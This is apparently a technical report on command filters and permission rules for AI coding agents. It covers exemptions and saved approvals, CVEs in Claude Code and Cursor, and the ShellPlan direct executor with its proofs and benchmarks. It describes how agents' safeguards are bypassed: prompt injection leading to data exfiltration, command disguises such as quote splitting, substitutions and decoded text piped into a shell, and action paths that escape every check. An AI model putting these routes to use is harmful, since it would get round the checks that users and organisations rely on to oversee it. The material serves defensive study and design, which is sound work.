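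Users who write their own patterns for arguments face the same difficulty. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile, citing a rule meant to let a download program contact only one website. The pattern would no longer match if the agent put an option before the address, used a different protocol, followed a redirect or stored the address in a variable. Each variation would cause an unnecessary prompt if the pattern were in an allow rule, and would get past the filter if it were in a deny rule.

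Anthropic suggests denying download programs and having the agent use a built-in tool for fetching web pages. That tool receives the address as a separate parameter, so a rule can check the site's name without searching for it in a line of text. But the rules that deny download programs can miss some commands, such as those that give a program's full path instead of its name. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for restrictions that have to hold.

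### Listing permitted options

A filter can instead list what each program may do. For every permitted program, the developer records which options are safe, which of them take a value, and how many operands the program may receive. An operand is an argument that is neither an option nor an option's value, and is usually a file name. The filter then checks a command in four steps:

1. It looks up the program and escalates the command if there is no entry for it.
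2. It sorts the arguments into options, values and operands.
3. It escalates the command if any option is missing from the list.
4. It counts the operands and escalates the command if there are too many.

For example, `head -n 5 notes.txt` prints the first five lines of a file. The filter's entry for `head` specifies that `-n` takes a value, so the filter assigns the 5 to that option and counts one operand, `notes.txt`. Without that information, it would count two. The count matters because some programs write their output to an extra file if one is named.

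This is an allowlist at the level of arguments, so forgetting an option leads to a prompt rather than a false approval. The filter for supercomputer jobs described earlier follows the same principle by refusing options it does not recognise. An early prototype of Li's filter, ShellPlan, had no option lists and allowed 32 of the 55 commands, while the finished version, which has them, allowed none. Other parts of the filter may also have changed between versions. Li designed the test too, so this result is less independent than those for the other products.

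Writing and maintaining the lists takes time. Li's lists cover only 20 programs. Li tested 1,213 options against the real programs to check that the lists correctly recorded which options take a value. An earlier round of testing found nine errors, and the final round found none. The results apply only to particular versions of the programs on Linux. The macOS versions of common tools accept some different options, so a filter for both systems needs separate entries.

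A developer also has to read the release notes of every listed program, because the filter keeps approving a permitted option even after an update changes what it does. If an update adds an option, the filter escalates it until someone reviews it.

Any program without an entry causes prompts, even if it is harmless. In recorded runs of coding agents, Li's filter would have escalated 221 steps that only read information, 68 of them because the read-only policy did not include `nl`, which numbers the lines of a file. A developer could add `nl` quickly, but agents use many such programs, and each needs its own review.

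Option lists work best when a program's arguments determine what it does. They help little with Python or npm, whose effects depend on code outside the command.

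## Exemptions: how exceptions arise and what they let through

A filter that escalates every unfamiliar command interrupts its users often, and they respond by writing exemptions. An exemption stops the interruptions immediately, while any harm it causes may come months later or never. Each one looks reasonable to the person who adds it, so exemptions accumulate.

### How many prompts a strict filter causes

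The table applies three of Li's measured escalation rates, including ShellPlan's, to a day when agents run 1,000 harmless read-only commands. The last column shows how many commands each filter allowed out of 316 others that a read-only policy should stop.

| Filter | Harmless commands escalated | Prompts per 1,000 | Average gap in an eight-hour day | Wrongly allowed, of 316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
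| ShellPlan | 7.45% | about 75 | 6.4 minutes | 0 |
| Mistral Vibe | 17.39% | about 174 | 2.8 minutes | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 22.98% | about 230 | 2.1 minutes | 2 |

A thousand read-only commands is a lot for one developer in a day. The 60 recorded agent runs in Li's study contained 564 read-only steps, or about nine per run. At that rate, a developer who starts 20 runs a day would get about 43 prompts from Codex CLI. Someone who supervises many agents at once could get as many prompts as the table shows.

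The rates may also underestimate those in real work. On the 456 read-only steps that Li took from runs on real software projects, Codex CLI would have escalated 27% and ShellPlan 25%.

### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed that most of an intrusion detection system's alarms can be false even if the system is very accurate. He starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among 10,000 people, the test will usually find the one who is ill, but about 100 healthy people will also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is to overlook how rare the disease is and guess 99%.

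For intrusion detection, let I mean that an event is an intrusion and A that the system raises an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are genuine:

P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [ P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I) ]

Axelsson assumed a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so P(I), the probability that an event is an intrusion, is 0.00002. If a system detected every intrusion and raised a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms would be genuine. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and two genuine ones, so only 2% would be genuine. The detection rate matters much less. If the system with the lower false-alarm rate caught only 70% of intrusions, the genuine share would fall from 66% to 58%.

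The same calculation works for an agent's prompts. Suppose an agent proposes one harmful command a day among 1,000 harmless ones, and the filter always escalates it. At Codex CLI's rate, one prompt in 231 would concern the harmful command, and at ShellPlan's rate, about one in 76. Most developers probably encounter harmful commands less often, so the share would be smaller. But harmful commands may come in clusters, for example after an agent reads a page with injected instructions, so an average over many days understates the danger in some sessions.

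Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers refused few of the dangerous commands, now provides more direct evidence.

A security officer can leave an alarm unread, but an agent's prompt is harder to ignore because the agent waits for an answer. A tired user can approve the action without reading the prompt, or write an exemption that prevents the next one.

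Base rates also make a bad exemption hard to notice. In Axelsson's example, 99,998 of the 100,000 events are harmless, so a system that never raised an alarm would still classify 99.998% of them correctly. Similarly, a developer who exempts far too much may see nothing go wrong for a long time and conclude the exemption is safe.

### Exclusion rules in the OWASP Core Rule Set

Operators of web application firewalls have faced pressure from false alarms for longer than users of coding agents have. The OWASP Core Rule Set's *False Positives and Tuning* warns that false alarms create pressure to disable the rules or remove the firewall altogether. The rule set therefore supports exemptions, which its maintainers call exclusions.

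In the guide's main example, a company runs the rules in a firewall in front of a WordPress blog, whose authors can use HTML tags in their posts. One rule treats such tags as a sign of cross-site scripting, an attack that inserts a program into a page so that other visitors' browsers run it. WordPress already limits which tags an author can use, but the firewall has no information about those limits, so it may block an ordinary post.

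The operator can exempt the post in several ways, from broad to narrow:

| What the operator excludes | What the firewall stops checking |
|---|---|
| A category of rules | All requests, for one type of attack |
| One rule | All requests, for one pattern |
| One rule at one address | Requests to that address, for one pattern |
| One field from one rule at one address | That field in those requests, for one pattern |

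An operator can add further conditions, such as the sender's network address or the day of the week. The CRS guide to moving from version 3 of the rules to version 4 recommends writing each exclusion "as narrowly as possible" (CRS, 2026).

A broad exclusion can still be reasonable. If a site uses no SQL database, its operator loses little by removing every rule about SQL attacks. But the exclusion is safe only while the site has no such database, and a programmer who adds one later may not know the exclusion exists.

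Operators sometimes have to make a broad exclusion because of a limit in the software. CRS builds some rules as chains of several conditions, and the firewall engine can exclude a field only from the first condition. An operator who needs to exclude the field from a later condition may have to remove the whole rule. An exclusion is not always necessary, however. Some programs send a header that CRS version 4 blocks, and CRS advises operators to check whether a setting can turn the header off before they weaken the rule.

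Old exclusions also need review because the rules they apply to change. The CRS project counts hundreds of changes between versions 3.3 and 4.0. If nobody remembers why a site's exclusions exist, the project suggests discarding them all. The operator then runs the new rules for at least two weeks, logging matches without blocking anything, and writes exclusions only for the harmless requests that appear in the log. This removes obsolete exclusions, but two weeks of traffic may not include rarely used administrative pages, so somebody has to test those by hand. Keeping the old exclusions takes less testing but may preserve some that the site no longer needs.

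Starting over is easier with a coding agent, because a developer who deletes all saved approvals can restore each one that is still useful by answering a single prompt.

### Exceptions that match unintended input

A filter must identify the input that an exception covers. If it relies on a feature that can be copied, it will also exempt any other input with that feature.

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber bypassed CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to score files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reports that Cylance's programmers had whitelisted certain files from a popular video game, perhaps because the product kept mistaking them for malware. The researchers found that the product favoured text from those files. When they appended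 such text to a known malicious program, the program's score rose from −852 to +999, although it worked as before.

Skylight tested 384 malicious programs. SC Media reported that almost 90% of the altered versions escaped detection, while CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) put the success rate at about 85%. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, disputed Skylight's description of the technique as a universal bypass, saying that it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. Even at the lowest of these rates, as CERT/CC pointed out, an attacker could easily find a file that worked.

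BlackBerry added checks to the parser to detect tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence on a score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected these changes to stop the published technique but doubted they would stop similar ones, because researchers had deliberately caused errors in comparable neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It knew of no public evidence on whether program files are equally easy to manipulate, so its doubt was based on inference rather than a test of the repaired product.

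The vendor could have written an exact exception that identified each game file by its cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's entire contents. Malware with pieces of the game attached would have had a different hash, so the exception would not have covered it. But the vendor would have had to add new hashes whenever the game changed.

Action filters can have the same weakness. An allow rule for a script usually identifies it by name, so an agent that can edit files can replace the contents and keep the name. A developer can test any exception by keeping the feature it matches on and changing everything else, and if the exception still applies, it is too loose.

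### Default allowlists that are too broad

Some exemptions come with the product, so a user may never learn of them. In August 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* described a flaw in one such exemption, Claude Code's built-in list of safe commands. Before version 1.0.4, the list was so broad that an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user for confirmation. An attacker needed prompt injection to exploit this reliably.

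A list of safe commands depends on what its author means by safe. If safe means changing nothing on the user's machine, the list can include commands that look up information but also send data to another machine. A developer who checks a default list for arguments that write files or start programs therefore also has to look for arguments that contact another machine.

Some of Anthropic's current exceptions to the built-in read-only list address this risk. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval if a command on Windows refers to a file on another computer, because Windows may send that computer the user's login credentials. It also asks if a read-only command for Docker, a program that manages containers, is directed at a machine other than the usual one.

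A flaw in a default affects every user at once, but the vendor can also repair it for everyone at once. Anthropic delivered the corrected list through Claude Code's automatic updates and later forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update. It could not have repaired thousands of hand-written rules this way.

### Actions that never reach the check

An action can also escape a filter without any rule to exempt it. Shell built-ins are commands that a shell runs itself instead of starting a separate program. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* reports that before version 2.3, Cursor's agent could run certain built-ins without approval even if they were not on the user's allowlist. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run these built-ins and change environment variables, altering the behaviour of commands the user trusted.

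The software company Docker explains that Cursor's filter looked for programs stored on disk, and shell built-ins are not stored there. The flaw therefore remained even with an empty allowlist, the strictest setting. A user might later approve a prompt for an ordinary git command without knowing that an earlier step had changed what the command would do. The prompt showed the command accurately, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed the change.

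Pillar Security reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026. Cursor's filter now requires approval for anything its parser cannot classify. This is stronger than adding the missing built-ins to a list, because it also covers commands nobody thought to list. Docker's explanation of the flaw agrees with NVD's, but Docker also uses the case to argue for sandboxes for coding agents, which it sells.

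In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) examined how much of an agent's activity reaches any check. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as starting a program, calling a tool server or opening a network connection directly. They compared eight designs, one with no check and seven with checks in different places. A check can sit in a gateway between the host program and its tool servers, inside the host program, or in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles requests for files and network connections.

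On their analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every check outside the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool's own code performs inside the host program
- requests through another program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- background processes that continue after the tool call ends
- requests that a tool server sends back to the host program

This is too pessimistic for some products. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file-reading and file-editing tools as an example of the first path, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's read and edit rules apply to them.

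For their measurements, the researchers replayed the same 15 actions from a script in each run, without a language model, while a kernel sensor recorded what happened. Before each run, they confirmed that the check was working by making sure it rejected a test action.

In the runs that combined a gateway with permission checks inside the host program, the checks covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes, program starts and direct network connections, took effect without any check. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. It missed one network message because it did not monitor that kind of operation. Together, the two setups would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues ran them separately.

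These 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the conclusions about the other 11 depend on analysis. The measurements also show only whether a check received an action, not whether it decided correctly. A developer would need both this kind of test and one such as ParseGap, which measures a filter's decisions but not whether commands reach the filter.

### Saved approvals

Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command in Claude Code saves a rule that applies throughout the same git repository. Approval to edit files is an exemption that expires when the session ends.

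If a user approves a line with several commands this way, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Each rule applies on its own, so a user who approves a download followed by a check of the downloaded file may also have approved the download without the check.

To avoid saving rules that allow too much, Claude Code offers to save a rule only if the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. When a user approves a particular file, it also marks any special characters in the file's name as ordinary text, so an asterisk does not become a wildcard. It does not do this for rules that users write themselves.

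A saved approval for a project's test command also covers later versions of the test script, even if a colleague has since added a step that uploads the results.

A repository can also include a settings file with allow rules, which would let a stranger write exemptions for anyone who downloads it. Claude Code therefore ignores these allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the repository's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only add restrictions. Personal settings normally need no approval, but if the file that holds them is part of the repository, Claude Code treats it as the repository's own.

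A user can review saved approvals in a list of all active rules, which shows the file each rule comes from. Removing a rule takes effect at the agent's next tool call. Users may forget to check the list, because a working exemption produces no prompts to remind them of it.

### Permitted domains that accept outgoing data

People usually allow a web domain so that an agent can read something there, but any request also sends information. The agent can put text of its choice in the page address, and the server receives that text even if the page doesn't exist.

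The danger of exempting a domain depends on who can read the data sent to it. A company's own documentation site may log requests where only its staff can read them. A code-hosting site is more dangerous because the same domain hosts both the user's projects and strangers' projects, and anyone with an account can publish there. Package registries accept both uploads and downloads. A rule that names only the domain does not distinguish between these uses.

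In Claude Code, such a rule can also affect more than the tool it names. If a user allows the page-fetching tool to access a domain, Claude Code adds that domain to the list of addresses that sandboxed shell commands may contact. Any program in the sandbox can then exchange data with that domain, although the user only allowed page fetching. A rule that allows the tool to fetch from everywhere, without naming a domain, does not change the list.

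Before allowing a domain, an administrator can check whether an outsider could read data that the agent sent there. If so, a proxy that inspects each request could permit downloads and refuse uploads, although it would still have to limit the text in requested URLs, which can also carry data. Keeping passwords and private files out of the agent's reach prevents it from leaking them to any domain. Docker warns that a network policy that blocks everything by default but permits a long list of domains is closer to allowing everything than it looks.

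### Whether an exception can override a block

The effect of an exemption also depends on what happens when another rule disagrees with it. Claude Code's order of deny, ask and allow means that the strictest matching rule decides. If the outcomes have the order allow < ask < deny, and R is the set of outcomes from all the rules that match a command, the decision is:

δ = max(R)

Adding an allow rule cannot change the maximum if R already contains "ask" or "deny". An administrator can therefore tell what the deny rules block without reading anyone's allow rules. But a user who wants to permit one command from a blocked group has to deny the others individually, so the denylist again misses any command the user leaves out.

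In Claude Code, a deny list can block all files whose names end in `.env`, which often hold passwords, and then exempt `sample.env`. The exemption affects only earlier entries from the same source, so a project's settings cannot weaken a block in the organisation's settings. An exemption also cannot unblock a file inside a folder that a rule blocks entirely.

Installed software can sometimes override the strictest rule. A user can add an extension, which Anthropic calls a mod, that makes its own decisions about tool calls. If the machine has no organisation-managed settings and the session does not use a business login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Installing a mod therefore requires more trust than adding an allow rule.

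By contrast, Li found that in one of the eight products, a user's allow rule could override a prompt that the product's own check required. Letting allow rules override built-in checks is generally dangerous because users usually write a rule with one ordinary command in mind and may not know about the check. For this reason, Claude Code doesn't let allow rules override some prompts, such as the one that appears before its file tools read from another computer on the network.

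Web application firewalls use the opposite order, since a CRS exclusion exists to override a blocking rule. This makes sense because the operator knows the site, while its developers at CRS have never seen it. For an agent, an exception to a block is easiest to justify when the same person is responsible for both. If an organisation writes the block and a developer, a downloaded project or the agent itself supplies the exception, the block should take precedence.

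### Exemptions that weaken another layer

Developers often combine a filter with a sandbox so that one can stop what the other misses. If the filter allows a harmful command with probability *p* and the sandbox independently fails to contain it with probability *q*, the command causes harm with probability *p* · *q*. If the filter's approval also turns off the sandbox, the probability of harm rises to *p*.

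Li found that in Codex CLI, a matching allow rule also switched off the operating-system sandbox. Of the 55 test commands that misused features of ordinary read-only programs, 39 could then take effect. With the sandbox alone, none of the 55 made a lasting change to the monitored files.

The 39 include commands whose prohibited effect was to start another program, while the sandbox test counted only changes to files. Li also calculated the 39 from the filter's decisions and the commands' effects in Bash, without running every command through the complete product. However, all ten live trials of the fault, five with each of two models, produced the prohibited effect without a sandbox. The gap between the two figures is too large for these differences in measurement to explain.

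It is understandable to relax the sandbox when a user approves an action. A user who approves a package installation expects it to work, and the installer may need a folder or website that the sandbox blocks. A narrower solution is to grant access to that folder or website and keep the other restrictions. Li proposes a stricter requirement, that approval should never relax the sandbox.

Skipping prompts because a sandbox is on can be safer than switching off the sandbox because a command was approved. By default, when a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, sandboxed shell commands can run without a prompt even if a general rule requires one for every shell command. Rules that require prompts for specific commands still apply. The sandbox replaces the prompt as protection, so skipping the prompt is reasonable only while the sandbox remains active. A product that also switched off the sandbox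 because of an approval could end up with neither protection.

Firewall exclusions can spread in a similar way. CRS allows only data formats the firewall can parse safely, but an operator can exempt another format for one page. If the operator does not also select the correct parser, the firewall may misread the request, and rules the operator never meant to exempt will miss attacks in it.

### Properties of a safe exemption

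If a developer wants an agent to run a project's tests without asking for approval, a safe exemption should be narrow, exact, logged, temporary and unable to relax other protections.

A developer can keep the exemption narrow by allowing `npm test` without arguments. Claude Code suggests the rule `npm test *`, which also allows any arguments, and these may change what the tests do.

To make the exemption more exact, the filter could store a hash of the file that defines the test command and prompt again when that file changes. This would catch a new upload step in the file, but not a change in the tests. Including the tests in the hash would cause a prompt after almost every edit, because coding agents routinely edit tests. An exemption for running code that the agent can edit cannot be fully exact, so some other protection has to limit what that code can do.

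A log should record each use of an exemption, with the time, the full command and the rule that allowed it. The developer can then delete unused exemptions and, if one proves unsafe, find out which commands it let through. Logs also create a risk, because commands can contain passwords. CRS describes a user whose password looks like the path of a program, so each login triggers a false alarm that writes the password to the error log. The filter should remove known secrets before it saves an entry.

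Expiring exemptions cause some prompts, but far fewer than a strict filter does. A developer with 20 exemptions that each last 30 days would see about 20 renewal prompts a month, or roughly one per working day. Each renewal is a chance to notice that the project has changed, although a developer who approves every renewal without checking gains little from it.

Finally, the exemption should skip only the approval prompt. Deny rules, checks on output files and the sandbox should apply to `npm test` as before. If the tests need a database or website that the sandbox blocks, the developer should have to grant that access separately, so that approving a command never also opens a network connection.

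## Checking and running the same interpretation of a command

Narrowing an exemption gives little protection if the shell runs a different command from the one the filter checked. A filter can reduce this risk by converting each command to canonical form before applying any rules. A stronger design has the executor run the filter's interpretation of the command instead of interpreting it again.

### Continue's evaluator

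Continue is an open-source coding agent that runs as an extension to a code editor or from the command line. According to Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey that the security company published in June 2026, Continue evaluates a command in five stages:

1. It splits the command into words and removes the quotation marks, so quoted and unquoted forms match the same rules.
2. It looks for variables and empty words. If it finds any, it asks the user, whatever program the command names.
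3. It extracts each command substitution and evaluates the inner command in the same way. The decision on the whole line can't be more permissive than the decision on the inner command.
4. It checks where pipes lead. If one command's output goes into a shell or an interpreter such as Python, it asks, because that output could be a program.
5. It compares the command with a built-in list of destructive patterns, such as formatting a disk. It refuses any match, even if the user's settings allow the command.

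Only the first stage produces a canonical form. The next three find parts of the command whose final text or effect the filter cannot determine, and escalate or evaluate them separately.

The code editor Zed has adopted something like the first stage. *Fix shell quote bypass in terminal permission system*, a change to its source code, removes differences in quoting from commands before the editor checks them against its rules. According to the accompanying explanation, any mistakes in shells with other quoting rules will be false alarms, never false approvals. This is plausible for deny rules, but an allow rule could in principle match the normalised text of a command that the other shell reads differently.

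### The survey of eleven agents

Adversa AI tested eleven popular open-source agents against five ways of disguising a command. An attacker can split a word with quotation marks, use a variable in place of a space, compute a program's name with a substitution, decode hidden text and pipe it into a shell, or choose another program or option with the same effect. If an agent had a filter, the testers ran the filter's own matching code on the cases that applied to it.

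Ten agents had protections that could be bypassed. Three of them compared patterns with the raw command text, including OpenCode, which approved all 16 of its cases, and Goose, which approved 22 of 23. Cline and Roo Code split commands into words first and did better, approving 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 in the configurations with an allowlist. Three agents had no filter except a prompt, and two relied on a container. Users can switch off both kinds of protection.

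Continue approved none of its 21 cases without asking. It also escalated or refused all 12 plainly destructive commands that the testers added as a check.

This protection depends on someone answering the prompts. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that runs commands that the evaluator would otherwise hold for approval. In live tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Continue's default mode refused or escalated all 24 attack commands. In automatic mode, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and only the list of destructive patterns stopped the other six.

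People use automatic mode because the evaluator prompts them for approval so often. A harmless command such as `mkdir "$(date +%Y-%m)"`, which creates a folder named after the current month, can trigger a prompt because it contains a command substitution. Any mention of the variable that holds the user's home folder can also trigger one. In the recorded agent runs that Li studied, Continue would have escalated 384 of 564 read-only steps.

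### Why a later test found false approvals

ParseGap, Li's comparison of filter decisions with what the commands do in Bash, later found that Continue wrongly approved 2 of 33 cases from published advisories and 9 of 55 cases based on program arguments. These results do not contradict Adversa AI's.

Adversa AI had already identified two gaps in the evaluator: substitutions inside quoted arguments, and the many programs whose options make them destructive. Li's 55 cases test the second gap directly and are far more varied than 21 cases spread over five kinds of disguise could be. The two advisory cases may have another cause, since Li also found that Continue's parser differs from Bash.

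The tests also used different standards. Adversa AI mainly looked for destructive commands that ran without a prompt, while Li counted any lasting file change or unlisted program as a violation of a read-only policy. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* reported that only one agent blocked all the tricks. That is true of the tested cases, but not of every command that uses the same tricks.

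Li's live trials are also consistent with Adversa AI's account of unattended use. Continue's command-line version allows shell commands by default when it runs without a user. In that mode, the prohibited effect occurred in all five trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in three of five with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Continue's evaluator approved the fewest of the 55 argument cases among the eight products in Li's study, so it remains a useful model for other developers. However, they can no longer expect its maintainers to close the gaps. Digital Today reported that Cursor had acquired Continue in June 2026, shortly before Adversa AI recommended Continue's design. By the time Li reported flaws to vendors on 22 November, Continue's repository was a read-only archive. Continue says its source code remains freely available for others to build on.

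### How ShellPlan removes the second interpretation

After approving a command, Continue passes the original text to a shell, which interprets it again. Li's own filter, ShellPlan, compiles the text into a plan, checks the plan, and starts the programs in it directly, never passing the original text to a shell.

A plan consists of single commands joined by operators such as `;`, `&&` and `|`. Each single command has three parts:

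*c* = ⟨*A*, *w*₀*w*₁…*w*ₙ, *R*⟩

*A* holds any variable settings at the start, *w*₀ is the program's name, the other words are its arguments, and *R* lists the redirections. The plan is typed, with each part labeled by its role, so a file name in *R* cannot later become an argument or another command.

Take the line `grep "tea" $DIR/*.txt | sort`, which finds the lines that contain "tea" in a folder's text files and sorts them.

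1. **Compile.** ShellPlan turns the line into a plan with two commands, `grep` and `sort`, joined by a pipe. If the line used syntax outside the supported subset of Bash, ShellPlan would escalate it.
2. **Authorise.** It checks every command in the plan, including any inside substitutions. The policy must permit the program, and the options and number of operands must match the program's specification. Variable settings must come from a short list, and a read-only policy permits output redirection only to `/dev/null`, a device that discards whatever it receives.
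3. **Expand.** It replaces `$DIR` and the asterisk with actual file names, following Bash's rules. It then checks the resulting arguments again, in case a file name looks like an option.
4. **Start.** It confirms that the `grep` and `sort` programs are outside the project folder, where an attacker could have planted a substitute. It then passes the finished list of arguments to the operating system through `execve`, the system call that starts a program.

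ShellPlan expands the command itself, so it can check the same arguments that the program will receive. A filter that reads only the command's text cannot check it after expansion.

Like ShellPlan, HTTP-Normalizer, the defence for web firewalls, builds a structure of permitted components. ShellPlan runs that structure directly, whereas HTTP-Normalizer uses it to write a new request that the firewall and the application must each parse.

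Some permitted programs need further precautions. ShellPlan always runs the text editor `sed` in a mode that disables its commands for writing files and running programs. Git can run helper programs named in a repository's settings, so before starting Git, ShellPlan reads those settings and proceeds only if every setting is on an allowlist. It also refuses to run Git alongside another command that could change the settings after the check.

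If the policy lets an agent write files, ShellPlan checks each destination during authorisation and again when it opens the file. The second check goes through the path one folder at a time without following symbolic links, so an attacker cannot swap a folder for a link between the two checks. ShellPlan also leaves any sandbox on, whatever it decides about a command.

### The two theorems and their assumptions

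Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. In the model, *s* is the command text, *P* is the plan compiled from it, and *N*(*P*) is the set of commands in that plan. *H* is a fixed set of read-only checks, such as the one that reads git's settings. Π ⊢ *P* means that the policy Π permits the plan, and *D*(*s*) is the set of processes that ShellPlan itself starts.

The first theorem states that ShellPlan runs only what it has checked:

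- If compilation fails or Π does not permit *P*, then *D*(*s*) ⊆ *H*, and ShellPlan opens none of the files named in the command's redirections.
- If Π ⊢ *P*, then *D*(*s*) ⊆ *N*(*P*) ∪ *H*, and no part of *s* reaches a shell.

The proof is by induction on the height of the plan. ShellPlan starts programs at only one point in its procedure, after the final checks, and a plan nested inside a substitution is always smaller than the plan around it.

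This theorem rules out parsing mismatches between the filter and a shell, but it says nothing about what a program does once it is running. The second theorem covers that, under two assumptions:

- **A1.** The programs, settings and environment variables that come from outside the project folder are trustworthy. An attacker controls only the files in the folder and other text the agent reads.
- **A2.** Each program with a specification behaves as the specification describes. Given permitted arguments, it writes only to its normal output, apart from two known exceptions, and starts no other program unless trusted settings direct it to.

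Let *D*\*(*s*) be all the processes that result from the command, including those started by other processes, and let *F*(*s*) be the files they write. If A1 and A2 hold, Π ⊢ *P*, and every program in *P* has a specification, then:

*D*\*(*s*) ⊆ *N*(*P*) ∪ *H* ∪ *T*

*F*(*s*) ⊆ *R*(*P*) ∪ *X*

*T* contains the helper programs that trusted settings start, and the bound on files does not cover files those helpers write. *R*(*P*) contains the permitted redirection targets. *X* contains the two exceptions: temporary files that `sort` creates, and routine updates to git's index, which is its record of the project's files.

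Much of the second theorem's practical value depends on A2, which concerns programs other people wrote. The shell no longer interprets the command again, but each program still interprets its own arguments, and ShellPlan's specifications have to match how it does so. Li checked which options take a value and also tested the 85 permitted git settings with nine git commands. Git started no unexpected program in any of the 765 runs. These tests support A2 for the versions tested, but they cannot cover every combination of permitted options.

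Neither theorem limits what a project's own code does. When Li added the test runner pytest to a read-only policy, 44 of 398 approved steps had prohibited effects, all of them from pytest.

### ShellPlan in tests

ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 harmful commands in ParseGap's six suites. Direct execution alone would probably not have achieved this, because the early prototype without option specifications allowed 32 of the 55 argument cases.

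Li also used ten language models to compare four setups. Six were leading commercial or open models, and four were smaller. Each model attempted nine tasks that contained a hidden attack and ten harmless tasks. The three filters had the same permissions. Nobody was available to approve escalated commands, so escalation counted as refusal, and the agent could then try something else.

| Setup | Successful attacks, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
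|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62 | 93 | none |
| Roo Code's filter | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Roo Code's filter stopped few attacks and still caused nine harmless tasks to fail. The judge, a copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a remote server, blocked most attacks and caused fewer harmless tasks to fail than either rule-based filter. It added about six seconds in total across all of a task's shell commands, which is tolerable when an agent works for several minutes. Li tested only this judge, and one with a different model or different instructions might do better or worse.

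ShellPlan stopped all 90 attack attempts but completed 13 fewer harmless tasks than the judge. The true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 4% at 95% confidence. Li then ran a larger set of disguised attacks, and none of the 250 attempts succeeded against ShellPlan, compared with 39 against OpenCode's filter and 146 without a filter.

Most of the lost tasks came from a part of the benchmark that Li designed to cause difficulty. Four of the ten harmless tasks included instructions to use shell features that ShellPlan does not support. ShellPlan escalated the first attempt every time, but the models still completed 25 of these 40 runs by rewriting the command or using another tool. On the six ordinary development tasks, ShellPlan completed 49 of 60 runs, compared with 53 without a filter and 50 with the judge.

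The six leading models completed all 36 of their ordinary runs with ShellPlan, and 56 of 60 harmless runs overall. The four smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without a filter. A strict filter therefore works best with an agent that can understand a refusal and write a plainer command. People who run a small model to save money or keep data on their own machines would lose more completed runs for the same protection.

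### Where ShellPlan fell short

ShellPlan admitted about three-quarters of the read-only steps in the recorded runs on real software projects. It admitted none of the 108 read-only steps in another collection, recorded with the agent OpenHands, because every command there began with `cd`, which changes folders and which ShellPlan does not support.

The failure has a narrow cause, and Li suggests fixing it by tracking the current folder inside the compiler. Until a developer adds this, an OpenHands user would have to approve every command or instruct the agent to work differently. ShellPlan also admitted only 434 of 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands paired with English descriptions. However, many commands in that collection do things a read-only policy should refuse.

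A filter that replaces the shell can also run a harmless command incorrectly. ShellPlan's results matched Bash's exactly on the 343 commands compared from the first collection of agent runs. It gave a wrong result for one NL2Bash command because a substitution inside a pipeline received no input. An agent could act on such wrong output without noticing, although the error is not a security failure.

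Li audited the code in three rounds, reading it line by line and generating test commands. Li found 15 faults in the first round, eight of which affected security, and 18 in the second, six of which did. Some let a command write outside the project through a file link, or swap a folder after authorisation. After repairs, none of the harmful commands in the third round succeeded under the read-only policy. But Li also found in that round that a specially prepared folder could bypass the protection of git's files when writing was enabled.

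These faults show how much code a direct executor needs. A conventional filter can leave expansion, redirection and pipes to Bash, which has had decades of testing. ShellPlan has to implement all three correctly, along with its security checks. The theorems describe what correct code would do, but 14 security faults in two rounds suggest that outside reviewers should check a new implementation before anyone relies on it.

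Li designed ShellPlan and built the attack suites and the benchmark, so the suites may favour faults Li had thought of. Li reduced this concern by freezing the code before the final tests and by fixing the criteria for judging ShellPlan before running it on the recorded agent runs and NL2Bash. Those criteria included a prediction of no wrong results, which the NL2Bash error disproved. No independent group has yet published an attempt to defeat ShellPlan.

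In a small trial, Li connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex CLI and turned off its built-in shell. Five attacks that had worked against the standard product then failed. The trial also exposed a flaw in Codex's start-up process, which runs before any command filter receives a command.

### LeanGuard and typed tool calls

An agent that books flights or handles refunds may never need a shell. It can call a tool such as `cancel_reservation` and supply the reservation number in a named field. The filter receives the tool's name and each value separately, so it doesn't have to interpret quotation marks, pipes or substitutions.

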